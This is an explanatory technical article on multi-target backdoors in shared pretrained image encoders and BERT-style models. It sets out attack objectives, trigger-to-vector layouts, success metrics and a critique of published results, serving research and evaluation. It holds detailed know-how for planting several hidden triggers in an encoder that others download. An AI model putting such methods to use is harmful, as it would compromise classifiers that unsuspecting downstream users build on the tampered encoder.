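# Multi-Target Backdoors in Shared Pretrained Image Encoders

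## How one encoder serves many classifiers, and what a multi-target backdoor is

An image encoder is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. Pictures with similar content get similar vectors, so a developer can train a classifier on these vectors with far fewer labelled examples than training a network from scratch would require. A company or laboratory pretrains one encoder on a very large image collection, and many other people build on it. Each classification problem they solve with its features is a *downstream task*, and the encoder plus the layers they add for one task is a *downstream classifier*.

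Anyone who can alter the encoder before others download it can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a picture contains a chosen pattern. Classifiers built on the altered encoder can inherit the behaviour even though nobody tampered with them. An attacker can also make the encoder *multi-target* by planting several backdoors, each designed to make classifiers predict a different class.

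Suppose a city downloads one encoder and builds three classifiers on it. One classifies traffic signs, one recognizes house numbers in street photographs, and one identifies animals in images from park cameras. The classifiers share only the encoder. They have no classes in common, and different departments may run them.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of encoders from Meta whose largest member has 7 billion parameters. With its weights held fixed, that model reached state-of-the-art results in object detection and image segmentation. A single pass of an image through such an encoder can serve several tasks, which saves computation, especially on small devices. The city's cameras could compute each feature vector once and send it to all three classifiers, but one altered file would then reach all three as well.

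### Training an encoder without class labels

Contrastive learning trains an encoder by comparing images with one another. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, each training step starts with a batch of $N$ unlabelled images. The algorithm makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair, and the other $2(N-1)$ copies in the batch serve as negatives. The encoder turns every copy into a feature vector, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps that vector to another vector $z$. The loss for a positive pair $(i,j)$ is

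$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as copies of one image move together and copies of different images move apart. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep the encoder. No label enters the process, yet a linear classifier on the fixed features reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. That matched a standard network trained with labels.

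OpenAI's CLIP learns from captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image–text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that their outputs lie in a common space. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairings of image and text and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones, with $N$ as large as 32,768. A picture of a dog therefore ends up near sentences about dogs. Later encoders such as SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder are trained in broadly the same way, with more than 40 billion pairs.

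### Building a classifier on the encoder

The method that needs the least computation leaves the encoder frozen, so its weights stay fixed. The developer runs labelled pictures through it and trains a small added network on the resulting vectors. This network can be a single linear layer or slightly larger. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) uses two hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons. Because this training doesn't change the encoder, anything an attacker has put into it is still there when the classifier goes into service.

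An image encoder with a matching text encoder can classify pictures without any labelled examples. For each class, the developer writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns it into a vector. The classifier assigns a picture to the class whose sentence has the most similar vector. This zero-shot method gave CLIP 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, but Radford and colleagues found it weak on specialised tasks such as recognising German traffic signs. Jia and colleagues compared zero-shot matching with a classifier that adds trained layers, using a clean CLIP encoder. On traffic signs, zero-shot accuracy was 29.83%, compared with 82.36% for added layers. On house numbers, it was 11.73%, compared with 70.60%. On STL10, a set of ten everyday classes such as horses and trucks, it was 94.60%, compared with 97.09%. The city could reasonably use the zero-shot method to name its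 animals but would have to train layers for the other two tasks.

Full fine-tuning trains the encoder and the added layers together on the downstream task. Each department would then have its own modified copy of the encoder, so the departments could no longer save work by sharing a single pass. Fine-tuning can also overwrite a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack, Latent Backdoor, whose success rate drops from 99% to 0% when the victim retrains every layer.

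### The backdoor and the attacker's position

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a backdoor pattern as a transformation of, or insertion into, an input that sets off behaviour chosen by an adversary, and gives a square of white pixels as an example. This pattern is the *trigger*, and the class the attacker wants the classifier to predict is the *target class*. A *trigger–target pair* is a trigger together with its intended task and class. In the city's case, a white square in the corner of any traffic-sign picture might make the classifier answer "stop sign". Pictures without the square get their usual answers, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

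An encoder has no classes, however, so the attacker cannot attach a label to the trigger. Instead, the attacker uses a *reference image*, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and alters the encoder until pictures with the trigger get nearly the same feature vector as that photograph. A later classifier that recognises the photograph as a stop sign will very probably label every picture with the trigger as a stop sign too.

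Jia and colleagues, who published the first backdoor attack on self-supervised encoders, consider two possible attackers: the provider who trained the encoder, and a third party who takes a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it, for example on GitHub. Both start with a clean encoder, a few reference images for each pair, and a *shadow dataset*, the unlabelled images they use while altering the encoder. Neither has access to the downstream training data or any influence on the training, so the classifiers can be compromised even if the city's own procedures are faultless.

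The threat exists only where the customer takes the encoder from an untrusted source. Jia and colleagues state this condition, and *DSBA* (2026), a more recent attack paper, repeats it. NIST considers this a realistic opportunity for attackers in generative AI, where developers commonly build on other people's pretrained models, and warns that some backdoors persist through the user's own fine-tuning.

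Jin and colleagues study that harder case for image encoders. Their victim fine-tunes the whole model on clean data, and their attacker makes up for this by knowing more in advance, namely the kind of task and what the target class means, which is enough to gather a small dataset of the same kind. For example, an attacker targeting pneumonia detection might collect public chest X-rays. Attackers with less control can instead post poisoned images online and wait for a provider to collect them for pretraining, as in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022).

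### Measuring an attack

*Clean accuracy* is the share of trigger-free test pictures that a classifier built on the clean encoder gets right. *Backdoored accuracy* is the same share with the altered encoder. An attacker wants the two to be close, since a drop would make users suspicious, but they need not be equal for the attack to go unnoticed. In one of Jia and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on house numbers rose from 58.50% to 68.93% after the attack. They suspect that the extra training happened to improve the features for that noisy dataset.

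The *attack success rate* is the share of test pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. For $N$ test pictures $x_i$, trigger $e$, target class $y$ and classifier $f$,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i \oplus e)=y\right]$$

where $x_i \oplus e$ is the picture with the trigger added and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets is true. The *baseline success rate* is the same quantity for a classifier built on the clean encoder. It ought to be small, but sometimes it is large, as four of Jia and colleagues' results show. In the first three rows the clean encoder is one they trained with SimCLR on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs.

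| Downstream task | Target class | Clean accuracy | Baseline success | Success after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (43 classes) | priority sign | 81.84% | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| STL10 (10 classes) | truck | 76.14% | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| House numbers (10 classes) | digit one | 58.50% | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| House numbers, CLIP zero-shot | digit zero | 11.73% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

For traffic signs and STL10, the baseline is about what an even spread over the classes would give. For house numbers it is 37.53%, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the digit one being the most common class in the unbalanced SVHN dataset. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the baseline for the same digit in the same dataset ranges from 20.79% to 46.11% across the four clean encoders on which they trained classifiers. Wrong guesses that fall into the common class probably also raise the baseline,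 and the white square may raise it too where it covers part of a digit. An attack with 40% success on house numbers may therefore have achieved almost nothing, while 40% on traffic signs would be a large effect.

Jin and colleagues use a stricter measure, the flip rate. It is the share of pictures from outside the target class that the classifier assigns to the target class only when the trigger is present. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset with two classes, the Latent Backdoor attack had an ordinary success rate of 57.02% but a flip rate of 1.89%. Almost all of the apparent success came from pictures that belonged to the target class or would have been assigned to it without the trigger. This problem nearly disappears when there are many classes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a 100-class task, the clean encoder's success rate was 0.4% or less.

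Evaluating an encoder with several triggers requires a separate baseline for each pair of trigger and target class, because the target classes differ in frequency and difficulty. It also requires a record of which class is predicted when a trigger fails. *Cross-activation* occurs when the white square should produce "stop sign" but produces "priority sign", the green square's target class. A *collision* occurs when both squares produce the same class in the traffic-sign task. A low success rate for the white square could reflect either of these or a trigger that does not work.

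### Four arrangements that look alike

An attack on "three targets" can mean different things. The table shows what an attacker might plant in the city's encoder in each case.

| Arrangement | In the city's encoder | Triggers | Different target classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several target classes in one task | White square for "stop sign", green square for "priority sign" | 2 | 2 |
| Several tasks with a target each | White square for "stop sign", green square for the digit one, purple square for "horse" | 3 | 3 |
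| One target class that occurs in several tasks | White square for "dog", in the parks' classifier and in another that the animal shelter builds | 1 | 1 |
| Several triggers for one class | White square and green square, both for "stop sign" | 2 | 1 |

Only the arrangements in the top two rows are fully multi-target, because only they require the encoder to map different triggers to different places in its feature space. When one task has two target classes, a single classifier has to distinguish the triggers, and the attacker can choose between wrong answers by choosing the square. When the targets are spread over several tasks, one alteration to the encoder compromises several classifiers. However, the encoder processes pictures from every task in the same way, so a white square on a house-number photograph still produces a vector like that of a stop sign, and the house-number classifier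 still has to return some digit. Having chosen the white square's effect on traffic signs, the attacker cannot separately choose its effect on other tasks.

The "dog" arrangement is a single-target attack, even though it makes more than one classifier fail, because it uses one trigger and one target class. Zhang and colleagues tested it with a class of hunting dogs and three downstream tasks sampled from ImageNet, all of which contained that class. Their text reports success rates of 89.9%, 91.6% and 90.1% for one poisoned encoder, but their table gives 92.7% and 90.4% for the last two. With either set of figures, the attack worked on all three tasks, and the attacker did not need to know what other classes they contained. The experiment shows that a single backdoor can affect several classifiers, but it does not test how many backdoors an encoder can hold.

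Using several triggers for one class does not add targets. Both of the city's squares can map to the same stop-sign vector, and they can become indistinguishable to the classifier without weakening the attack. Using several reference images for one class doesn't add targets either. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks with a single trigger. Used alone, the photographs gave success rates of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%, because two of them were misclassified. Together they gave 99.24%, so the extra photographs protected the attacker against choosing a bad one.

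Real attacks can mix the two multi-target arrangements. Jia and colleagues write the attacker's plan as a list of pairs $(T_i, y_i)$, each a task and a class, with a trigger $e_i$ for each pair. The same task may appear more than once. For example, an attack that targets two traffic signs and one digit has three pairs over two tasks. Giving only the number of targets would not distinguish this attack from one that targets three signs in one task, where all three triggers compete inside a single classifier.

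## Theory: how several triggers fit into one feature space

An attacker with several trigger–target pairs has to fit them all into one set of encoder weights. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that a backdoor in contrastive learning changes the geometry of the features as well as a classifier's boundaries between classes. Whether several triggers can coexist therefore depends largely on where the encoder places the triggered images in feature space and how later classifiers divide that space.

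### One objective for all the pairs

Jia and colleagues start with a clean encoder $f$ and train a copy of it, $f'$. Their attacker has $t$ pairs, and pair $i$ has a trigger $e_i$ and $r_i$ reference images, $x_{i1}$ to $x_{ir_i}$. The shadow dataset is $D_s$, and $|D_s|$ is the number of images in it. The function $s$ is cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). Training minimises

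$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights, both 1 by default. Each of the three losses is an average similarity with a minus sign in front, so a lower loss means more similar vectors.

The matching loss $L_0$ brings triggered pictures to their references:

$$L_0 = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{r_i}\sum_{x\in D_s} s\big(f'(x\oplus e_i),\,f'(x_{ij})\big)}{|D_s|\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i}$$

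In the city's encoder, this loss pulls every picture with the white square towards the photograph of a stop sign and every picture with the green square towards a photograph of the digit one. On its own, it would allow the photograph and the triggered pictures to meet anywhere in the feature space, including a place where the traffic-sign classifier gives some other answer. The reference loss $L_1$ prevents this by keeping each reference image close to its original features:

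$$L_1 = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{r_i} s\big(f'(x_{ij}),\,f(x_{ij})\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i}$$

The clean loss $L_2$ does the same for the shadow images without triggers, so that classifiers built on the altered encoder stay accurate:

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s} s\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)$$

Jia and colleagues removed each loss in turn from an attack with one target, the STL10 class "truck". The clean classifier's accuracy was 76.14%.

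| Loss removed | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Matching loss $L_0$ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Reference loss $L_1$ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Clean loss $L_2$ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without the matching loss, the attack does no better than the baseline of 10.38%. Removing the clean loss hurts the attack just as much, although that loss is meant to preserve accuracy. Jia and colleagues explain that the classifier then becomes so inaccurate that it misclassifies the reference image itself. An attacker therefore has a reason to protect clean accuracy even if nobody checks it.

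### What the averaging implies

The denominator of $L_0$ grows with the number of pairs. With three pairs and one reference image each, the terms for the white, green and purple squares each count for a third of the matching loss. The reference loss splits the same way. The clean loss contains no $t$, so it keeps its full weight. For any one pair, the losses are therefore balanced as in a single-target attack with $\lambda_2 = 3$ instead of 1.

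That could matter, because in Jia and colleagues' single-target tests the success rate began to fall once $\lambda_2$ rose above about 1. But the weights only affect which requirement is compromised when the encoder cannot meet them all. No two requirements contradict each other if each pair has one reference and the triggers are distinct and absent from the clean shadow images. $L$ cannot fall below $-(1+\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, however many pairs there are. Jia and colleagues' attacks on three targets worked at the default weights, and an attacker who had problems could lower $\lambda_2$. The formula therefore does not limit the number of targets, so any limit has to come from what the network can learn and from the classifiers that people later build on it.

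Triggers with more reference images have a larger share of the matching loss. If the attacker has three photographs of stop signs, one of a digit and one of a horse, the white square, which is paired with the stop signs, accounts for three fifths of the loss and each of the other squares for one fifth. If the purple square then performs worst, the cause may be its small share rather than crowding in the feature space. An evaluator comparing triggers within one encoder therefore needs to know how many reference images each had.

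### Why triggered pictures collapse onto the reference

The matching loss rewards similarity to the reference, but it also removes information from the triggered pictures. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, show this by splitting the feature vector of a triggered picture in two. Let $u$ be the reference image's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and let $v$ be the triggered picture's vector. Then

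$$v = \alpha u + v_\perp, \qquad \alpha = v^{\top}u$$

where $\alpha u$ is the part along the reference direction and $v_\perp$ is the remainder, at right angles to it. The remainder holds whatever else the encoder has picked up from the picture. In their example, this is a panda and some trees. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is

$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

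and the attacker's loss is 1 minus this quantity. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}=-\frac{\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}{(\alpha^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2)^{3/2}},\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}=\frac{\alpha}{2(\alpha^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2)^{3/2}}$$

When $\alpha$ is positive, the loss falls as $\alpha$ grows and as the remainder shrinks, so gradient descent increases $\alpha$ and reduces the remainder. The panda and the trees fade from the feature vector, and all pictures with the trigger gather in a tight cluster around $u$. Chen, Gui and colleagues call this compression. During training, they saw the spread of the triggered features at right angles to the reference direction shrink as the attack became effective. They use compression to explain why attackers who control the training do better than attackers who can only post poisoned images. Earlier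 poisoning methods made the trigger appear together with the target object but did nothing to suppress the rest of the picture.

Chen, Gui and colleagues treat alignment and compression as two objectives, in which $\alpha$ grows without limit and $v_\perp$ goes to zero. Since cosine similarity ignores length, both reduce a single angle $\theta$ between $v$ and the reference direction $u$, where $\tan\theta = \lVert v_\perp\rVert/\alpha$. The derivatives also show that compression doesn't always operate from the start. If a triggered image's vector $v$ starts more than 90° from $u$, $\alpha$ is negative, and increasing $\lVert v_\perp\rVert$ lowers the loss until the angle falls below 90°.

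Their analysis covers one trigger but extends directly to several, because $L_0$ is an average of single-trigger terms. Each trigger has its own reference direction $u_i$ and remainder. A successful multi-target encoder has one tight cluster per trigger, in addition to its normal arrangement of clean pictures.

### How tight the clusters have to be

As a hypothetical example, suppose the white square stands for "stop sign" and the green square for "priority sign", and a traffic-sign classifier assigns each picture to whichever of the two reference directions is closer in angle. The boundary then lies halfway between the references. If they are 90° apart, a picture with the white square can move up to 45° from its reference towards "priority sign" before its label flips, but only 15° if they are 30° apart.

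| Angle between references | Largest safe stray | Cosine similarity needed | Largest safe remainder, relative to $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 45° | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 30° | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 30° | 15° | 0.97 | 0.27 |

The remainder can be as large as the aligned part when the references are at right angles, but only about a quarter as large when they are 30° apart. Similar classes therefore need tighter collapse, so two speed-limit signs are harder to target together than a stop sign and a horse would be in a task that contained both.

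These figures assume the worst case, in which the picture strays directly towards the other reference. A space with hundreds of dimensions has many other directions to stray in. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the references and $c$ is the cosine between the direction of the stray and the direction that leads to the other reference, the label flips when

$$\tan\theta > \frac{\tan(\varphi/2)}{c}$$

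A value of $c = 0.1$ would be unusually large for a random direction in 512 dimensions. At that value, even references 30° apart tolerate a stray of about 70°.

Real strays, though, depend on the picture's own content, which the remainder still carries. If the collapse is incomplete, a photograph of a priority sign with the white square on it strays towards "priority sign". The classifier then gives the correct answer, which is also the green square's target. Counting this as cross-activation would be a mistake, so it is safer to leave out pictures that truly belong to the other trigger's target class.

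The halfway boundary is exact only for some classifiers. A zero-shot classifier picks the class with the closest direction, but its directions come from sentences, and a photograph of a stop sign may not point in exactly the same direction as "A photo of a stop sign". Trained layers can put the boundary elsewhere and can give a rare class a very small region. If the classifier misclassifies the only reference image, as it did with two of Jia and colleagues' truck photographs, the attack fails no matter how tight the cluster is, because the cluster forms on the wrong side of the boundary.

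The angle between two targets' features matters only when both targets are classes in the same classifier. If the features of the stop sign and the digit one were 30° apart, the traffic-sign classifier would be unaffected, since it has no class for digits. Each trigger's features would only need to be separate from those of the other classes in its own task. Three targets in three different tasks should therefore be easier to separate than three similar targets in one task, provided the encoder can recognise the three triggers equally well in both cases.

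### Triggers tied to preset vectors

To use a reference image, the attacker must choose a target class in advance. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack without reference images, called NeuBA ("neuron-level backdoor attack"). The attacker chooses an output vector $v_k$ for each trigger $k$ and adds a loss to ordinary pretraining that trains the encoder to return $v_k$ for any input with that trigger. The attacker doesn't need to know the downstream tasks. The paper's image triggers are six small chessboard patterns.

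Suppose a user then adds a linear classification layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$. Every picture with trigger $k$ gets the same class scores, $Wv_k + b$, and therefore the same label. That label depends on $W$ and $b$, which the user's training determines. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also allow the encoder to change, but expect fine-tuning to barely alter its response to a rare trigger. In their tests, the same trigger produced different labels when they repeated the fine-tuning with a different random seed. The attacker learns which label a trigger produces only after fine-tuning, for instance by submitting an input that contains only the trigger.

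A classifier assigns every point in the feature space to one of its classes, so two preset vectors can collide by falling in the same class's region. The attacker therefore plants several triggers with vectors far apart and hopes that at least one falls in each class's region.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to language models. It argues that with two classes, the best partner for a vector $V$ is its opposite, $-V$, because the scores $-WV+b$ are as close as the attacker can get to reversing $WV+b$. The offset can still make both triggers produce the same class. The difference between the two class scores is $w^{\top}V + b$, where $w$ and $b$ now stand for the differences in weights and offsets. If $b$ is larger than $|w^{\top}V|$, this difference is positive for both $V$ and $-V$.

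For tasks with more classes, Ji, Shen and colleagues compare two layouts. In the "staircase" layout (their POR-1), they divide the vector into $n$ equal blocks. The first trigger's vector has $-1$ in every block, and each further trigger switches one more block to $+1$, giving $n+1$ vectors. In the "corner" layout (POR-2), they divide the vector into $m$ blocks and use every combination of $-1$ and $+1$, giving $2^m$ vectors. With $n=8$, neighbouring staircase vectors agree in seven of eight blocks, so their cosine similarity is 0.75 and the angle between them is about 41°. With $m=3$, neighbouring corner vectors agree in two of three blocks, so their cosine similarity is 0.33 and the angle is about 71°.

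### How many classes random landings reach

A simple calculation shows how costly collisions can be. As an illustration, suppose 8 triggers land independently among 10 classes, each class being equally likely. A given class is missed by one trigger with probability 0.9 and by all eight with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. The expected number of different classes reached is

$$10\left(1-0.9^{8}\right)\approx 5.7$$

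The eight triggers all reach different classes in about 1.8% of cases. An attacker who needs one particular class has a 57% chance of reaching it with eight triggers, and would need 22 to raise that chance to 90%. Reaching every class would take about 29 triggers on average.

The average number of classes that the triggers reach is highest when all classes occupy equal regions of the feature space. If one class occupied half of the space and the other nine shared the rest equally, 8 triggers would reach about 4.3 classes on average.

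Ji, Shen and colleagues planted triggers in BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional features, and then fine-tuned it. They repeated this ten times and averaged the share of classes that at least one trigger reached. The last column of the table shows the random-landing formula's values for the same numbers of triggers and classes.

| Task | Layout | Triggers | Classes reached, measured | Classes reached, random landing |
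|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (4 classes) | staircase | 9 | 75% | 92% |
| AGNews | corners | 8 | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects (4 classes) | staircase | 9 | 77.5% | 92% |
| Subjects | corners | 8 | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube (9 classes) | staircase | 9 | 45.6% | 65% |
| YouTube | corners | 8 | 67.8% | 61% |
| YouTube | staircase | 17 | 58% | 86% |
| YouTube | corners | 16 | 82% | 85% |

The corner layout does about as well as chance, and the staircase layout does clearly worse. Ji, Shen and colleagues take the corners' advantage over the staircase as support for their view that the classes' regions are spread evenly over the feature space. The comparison with chance makes this doubtful, because eight well-spread vectors should beat chance by more than a few points if the four regions are equal and evenly placed.

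Du, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *UOR* that vectors chosen by hand tend to bunch in one part of the space, so they let training find the vectors instead. Their method groups the clean texts together and the texts with each trigger together, then pushes the groups apart. They count a class as covered only if a trigger reaches it with at least 90% success. With 15 triggers in BERT, the corner layout covered none of the 10 classes in a task on question topics and 21% of the 14 classes in an encyclopedia task. Learned vectors, combined with a search for better trigger words, covered 70% and 64%. If each trigger landed on a class at random, the expected coverage would be 79% and 67%, but without the 90% success requirement. Spreading the vectors helps a great deal, but it doesn't give the attacker the control that a well-chosen reference image does.

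Du and colleagues' results also include an unusually clear collision. In a two-class hate-speech task, all three triggers in the corner layout produced the same label. Their average success rate was 100% when each trigger was measured against the label it produced, but success averaged over the two labels was 50%. Reporting only the average over triggers would make the attack look perfect, although no trigger produced the other label.

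The evidence for image encoders is thinner. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested NeuBA only on image tasks with two classes, where six triggers assigned to classes at random would cover both 97% of the time. They also report the best result for each class across several random seeds, which hides collisions in individual runs. Even so, in a VGG network with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal signals, all six triggers produced the same label on two of the three tasks. They saw the same tendency in ResNets. They noticed unusually large batch-normalisation parameters in the altered network and guess that the backdoor is stored there and becomes biased when the user's data differ from the pretraining data. If that is right, the collision arises inside the encoder during fine-tuning, and placing the preset vectors further apart would not necessarily prevent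 it.

### Whether the number of dimensions is a limit

ResNet-18, the network behind the encoders that Jia and colleagues trained themselves, returns 512 numbers per picture. This does not limit it to 512 targets. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for at most $n$ directions that are all exactly at right angles to one another (*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, 2025), but triggers only have to end up on the correct side of a boundary, which does not require exact right angles.

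Many more directions are available if they only need to be nearly orthogonal. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) quotes a result of Kainen and Kůrková that there are at least $e^{n\varepsilon^2/2}$ directions in which the cosine between any two is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. For $n = 512$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this guarantees about 28,000 directions, all at least 78° apart. In the halfway-boundary illustration, the safe stray would shrink only from 45° to 39°. An attacker also doesn't have to search hard for these directions, since *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) shows that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are very probably almost orthogonal, even when there are a great many of them. The formula is only a lower bound, and it is weak when $\varepsilon$ is small. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it guarantees just 13 directions, fewer than the 512 that are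 exactly orthogonal.

Classifiers can use such crowded arrangements. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, show that when a network has many more classes than feature dimensions, training under certain conditions arranges the features so that the smallest margin between any class and the rest is as large as possible. The proof treats the features as freely adjustable points on a sphere. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) defends a similar idealisation by arguing that modern networks have enough parameters to align a feature with any direction. Backdoors can also outnumber feature dimensions in practice. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, trained a ResNet-18 classifier, which has 512 feature dimensions, to learn a separate trigger for each of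 ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Because that classifier was trained with labels, the result doesn't settle whether encoders trained without labels can do the same.

The dimension argument leaves out several limits that are probably tighter. An attacker who uses reference images cannot choose just any free direction among the 28,000, because each direction must be that of a real class, and real classes cluster together. Schneider and colleagues described each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes by 30 yes-or-no features taken from another network and turned each description into a trigger. Thirty such features allow more than a billion combinations, but some similar classes still received the same description. The problem may be worse for a traffic-sign task, because an encoder trained on animals and vehicles gives all the signs similar features.

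The encoder also has to distinguish the triggers before it can map them to different targets. Two squares that differ slightly in colour may be indistinguishable after an image has been resized or compressed, however far apart their targets are. The same weights have to produce both the clean features and the response to every trigger. Chen, Gui and colleagues attribute the lower success they saw with more target classes to this sharing of capacity, but they did not test the explanation, for example by repeating the attack in larger networks. Triggers can also reinforce each other. Schneider and colleagues designed the triggers of similar classes to look alike and found that learning some of them made the network more susceptible to the others.

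The geometry describes pictures with only one trigger. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025), which discusses nearly orthogonal directions in language models, warns that a huge set of directions is not necessarily readable when many are active at once. Jia and colleagues' objective includes no pictures with two triggers, so it doesn't determine how the city's traffic-sign classifier would label a photograph with both the white square and the green one.

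## Experiments that edit the encoder's weights

The loss for planting several backdoors sets no limit on their number, so any limit has to be found by testing trained encoders. Researchers start from a clean encoder, train several trigger–target pairs into its weights and measure each pair's success rate in a classifier built on the encoder. Jia and colleagues did this with three pairs at a time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used five in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*. Of the eleven success rates they report, ten are above 98% and one is 93.35%.

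### Three targets in one encoder

Jia and colleagues start both of their multi-target tests from a ResNet-18 encoder that they trained with SimCLR on CIFAR10. The shadow dataset is the 50,000 CIFAR10 training pictures, and each target has one reference photograph from the internet. The triggers are non-overlapping 10×10-pixel squares on 32×32-pixel pictures: white in the bottom right corner, green in the upper left corner and purple in the centre. After 200 passes through the shadow dataset, Jia and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a classifier for each task.

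One altered encoder had backdoors targeting three STL10 classes, and another had backdoors targeting one class from each of three tasks. The table compares them with single-target encoders, which all used the white square as the trigger.

| Test | Target | Success, single target | Success, three targets | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy, three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | STL10: airplane | not reported | 99.73% | 76.14% | 75.61% |
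| One task | STL10: horse | not reported | 99.86% | 76.14% | 75.61% |
| One task | STL10: truck | 99.73% | 100.00% | 76.14% | 75.61% |
| Three tasks | Traffic signs: priority sign | 98.64% | 93.35% | 81.84% | 82.98% |
| Three tasks | House numbers: digit one | 99.14% | 100.00% | 58.50% | 69.74% |
| Three tasks | STL10: truck | 99.73% | 100.00% | 76.14% | 75.75% |

In the one-task test, a single classifier has to separate all three triggers. It assigns only about 22 of the 8,000 test pictures with the airplane trigger to any other class, so cross-activation towards "horse" and "truck" combined is at most 0.27%. The maximum is 0.14% for the horse trigger and zero for the truck trigger. One classifier can therefore handle three targets with almost no confusion, at least when the classes look this different. Targeting two similar STL10 classes, such as cars and trucks or cats and dogs, would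 have been a harder test because their reference features lie closer together.

The three-task test provides much less evidence about cross-activation. Three triggers and three classifiers make nine combinations, but Jia and colleagues report only the three in which a trigger is tested on the classifier for its own target task. Their results don't show, for example, which digit the house-number classifier predicts for an image with the traffic-sign trigger.

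An ordinary accuracy check would miss both attacks. The largest drop in accuracy is 0.53 percentage points, equivalent to about 42 of the 8,000 STL10 pictures. Accuracy on traffic signs and house numbers is higher than with the clean encoder, as it was after the single-target attacks.

Jia and colleagues also keep the batch-normalisation parameters fixed while they plant the backdoors, and the encoder doesn't change afterwards. This rules out the mechanism that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suspected had made NeuBA's triggers collide. The good separation may therefore depend partly on the frozen encoder, and might be lost if the customer retrained everything.

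### The weaker result on traffic signs

The traffic-sign attack failed on about 170 of 12,600 test pictures with one target and about 840 with three. Both tests use the same pictures, so luck in choosing them cannot explain the fivefold increase. It is less clear that the two extra targets caused it.

The triggers changed between the tests, which complicates the comparison. Jia and colleagues assign the white, green and purple squares to the three tasks "respectively" without listing the tasks in that sentence. If they follow the order of their results, the traffic signs kept the white square in the same corner, so a changed trigger cannot explain the drop. If they follow the order in which they describe the datasets, the traffic signs got the green square, and the change might explain it. The new triggers might also explain why the other two tasks improved. In a single-target attack on STL10,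 replacing the white square with a random pattern raised success from 99.73% to 100%.

Another complication is that Jia and colleagues report one result per setting, with no repeats under different random seeds. Some of their single-target results show how far success can move when nobody adds a target:

| Single-target attack | What changed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10: truck | Classifier's learning rate ten times higher | 99.73% | 93.96% |
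| STL10: truck | Attacker's learning rate ten times lower | 99.73% | 97.76% |
| Traffic signs: priority sign | Encoder pretrained on STL10 instead of CIFAR10 | 98.64% | 95.04% |
| Traffic signs: priority sign | 10,000 food photographs as shadow dataset, instead of 10,000 CIFAR10 training pictures | 98.19% | 93.27% |

The change in the classifier's learning rate is the most informative, because the customer, not the attacker, chooses that rate. It lowered attack success by 5.77 points, slightly more than the 5.29 points lost on traffic signs, while accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. These results come from deliberate changes of setting, so they don't measure random variation between identical runs, but they do show that ordinary training choices can cause a drop of about five points.

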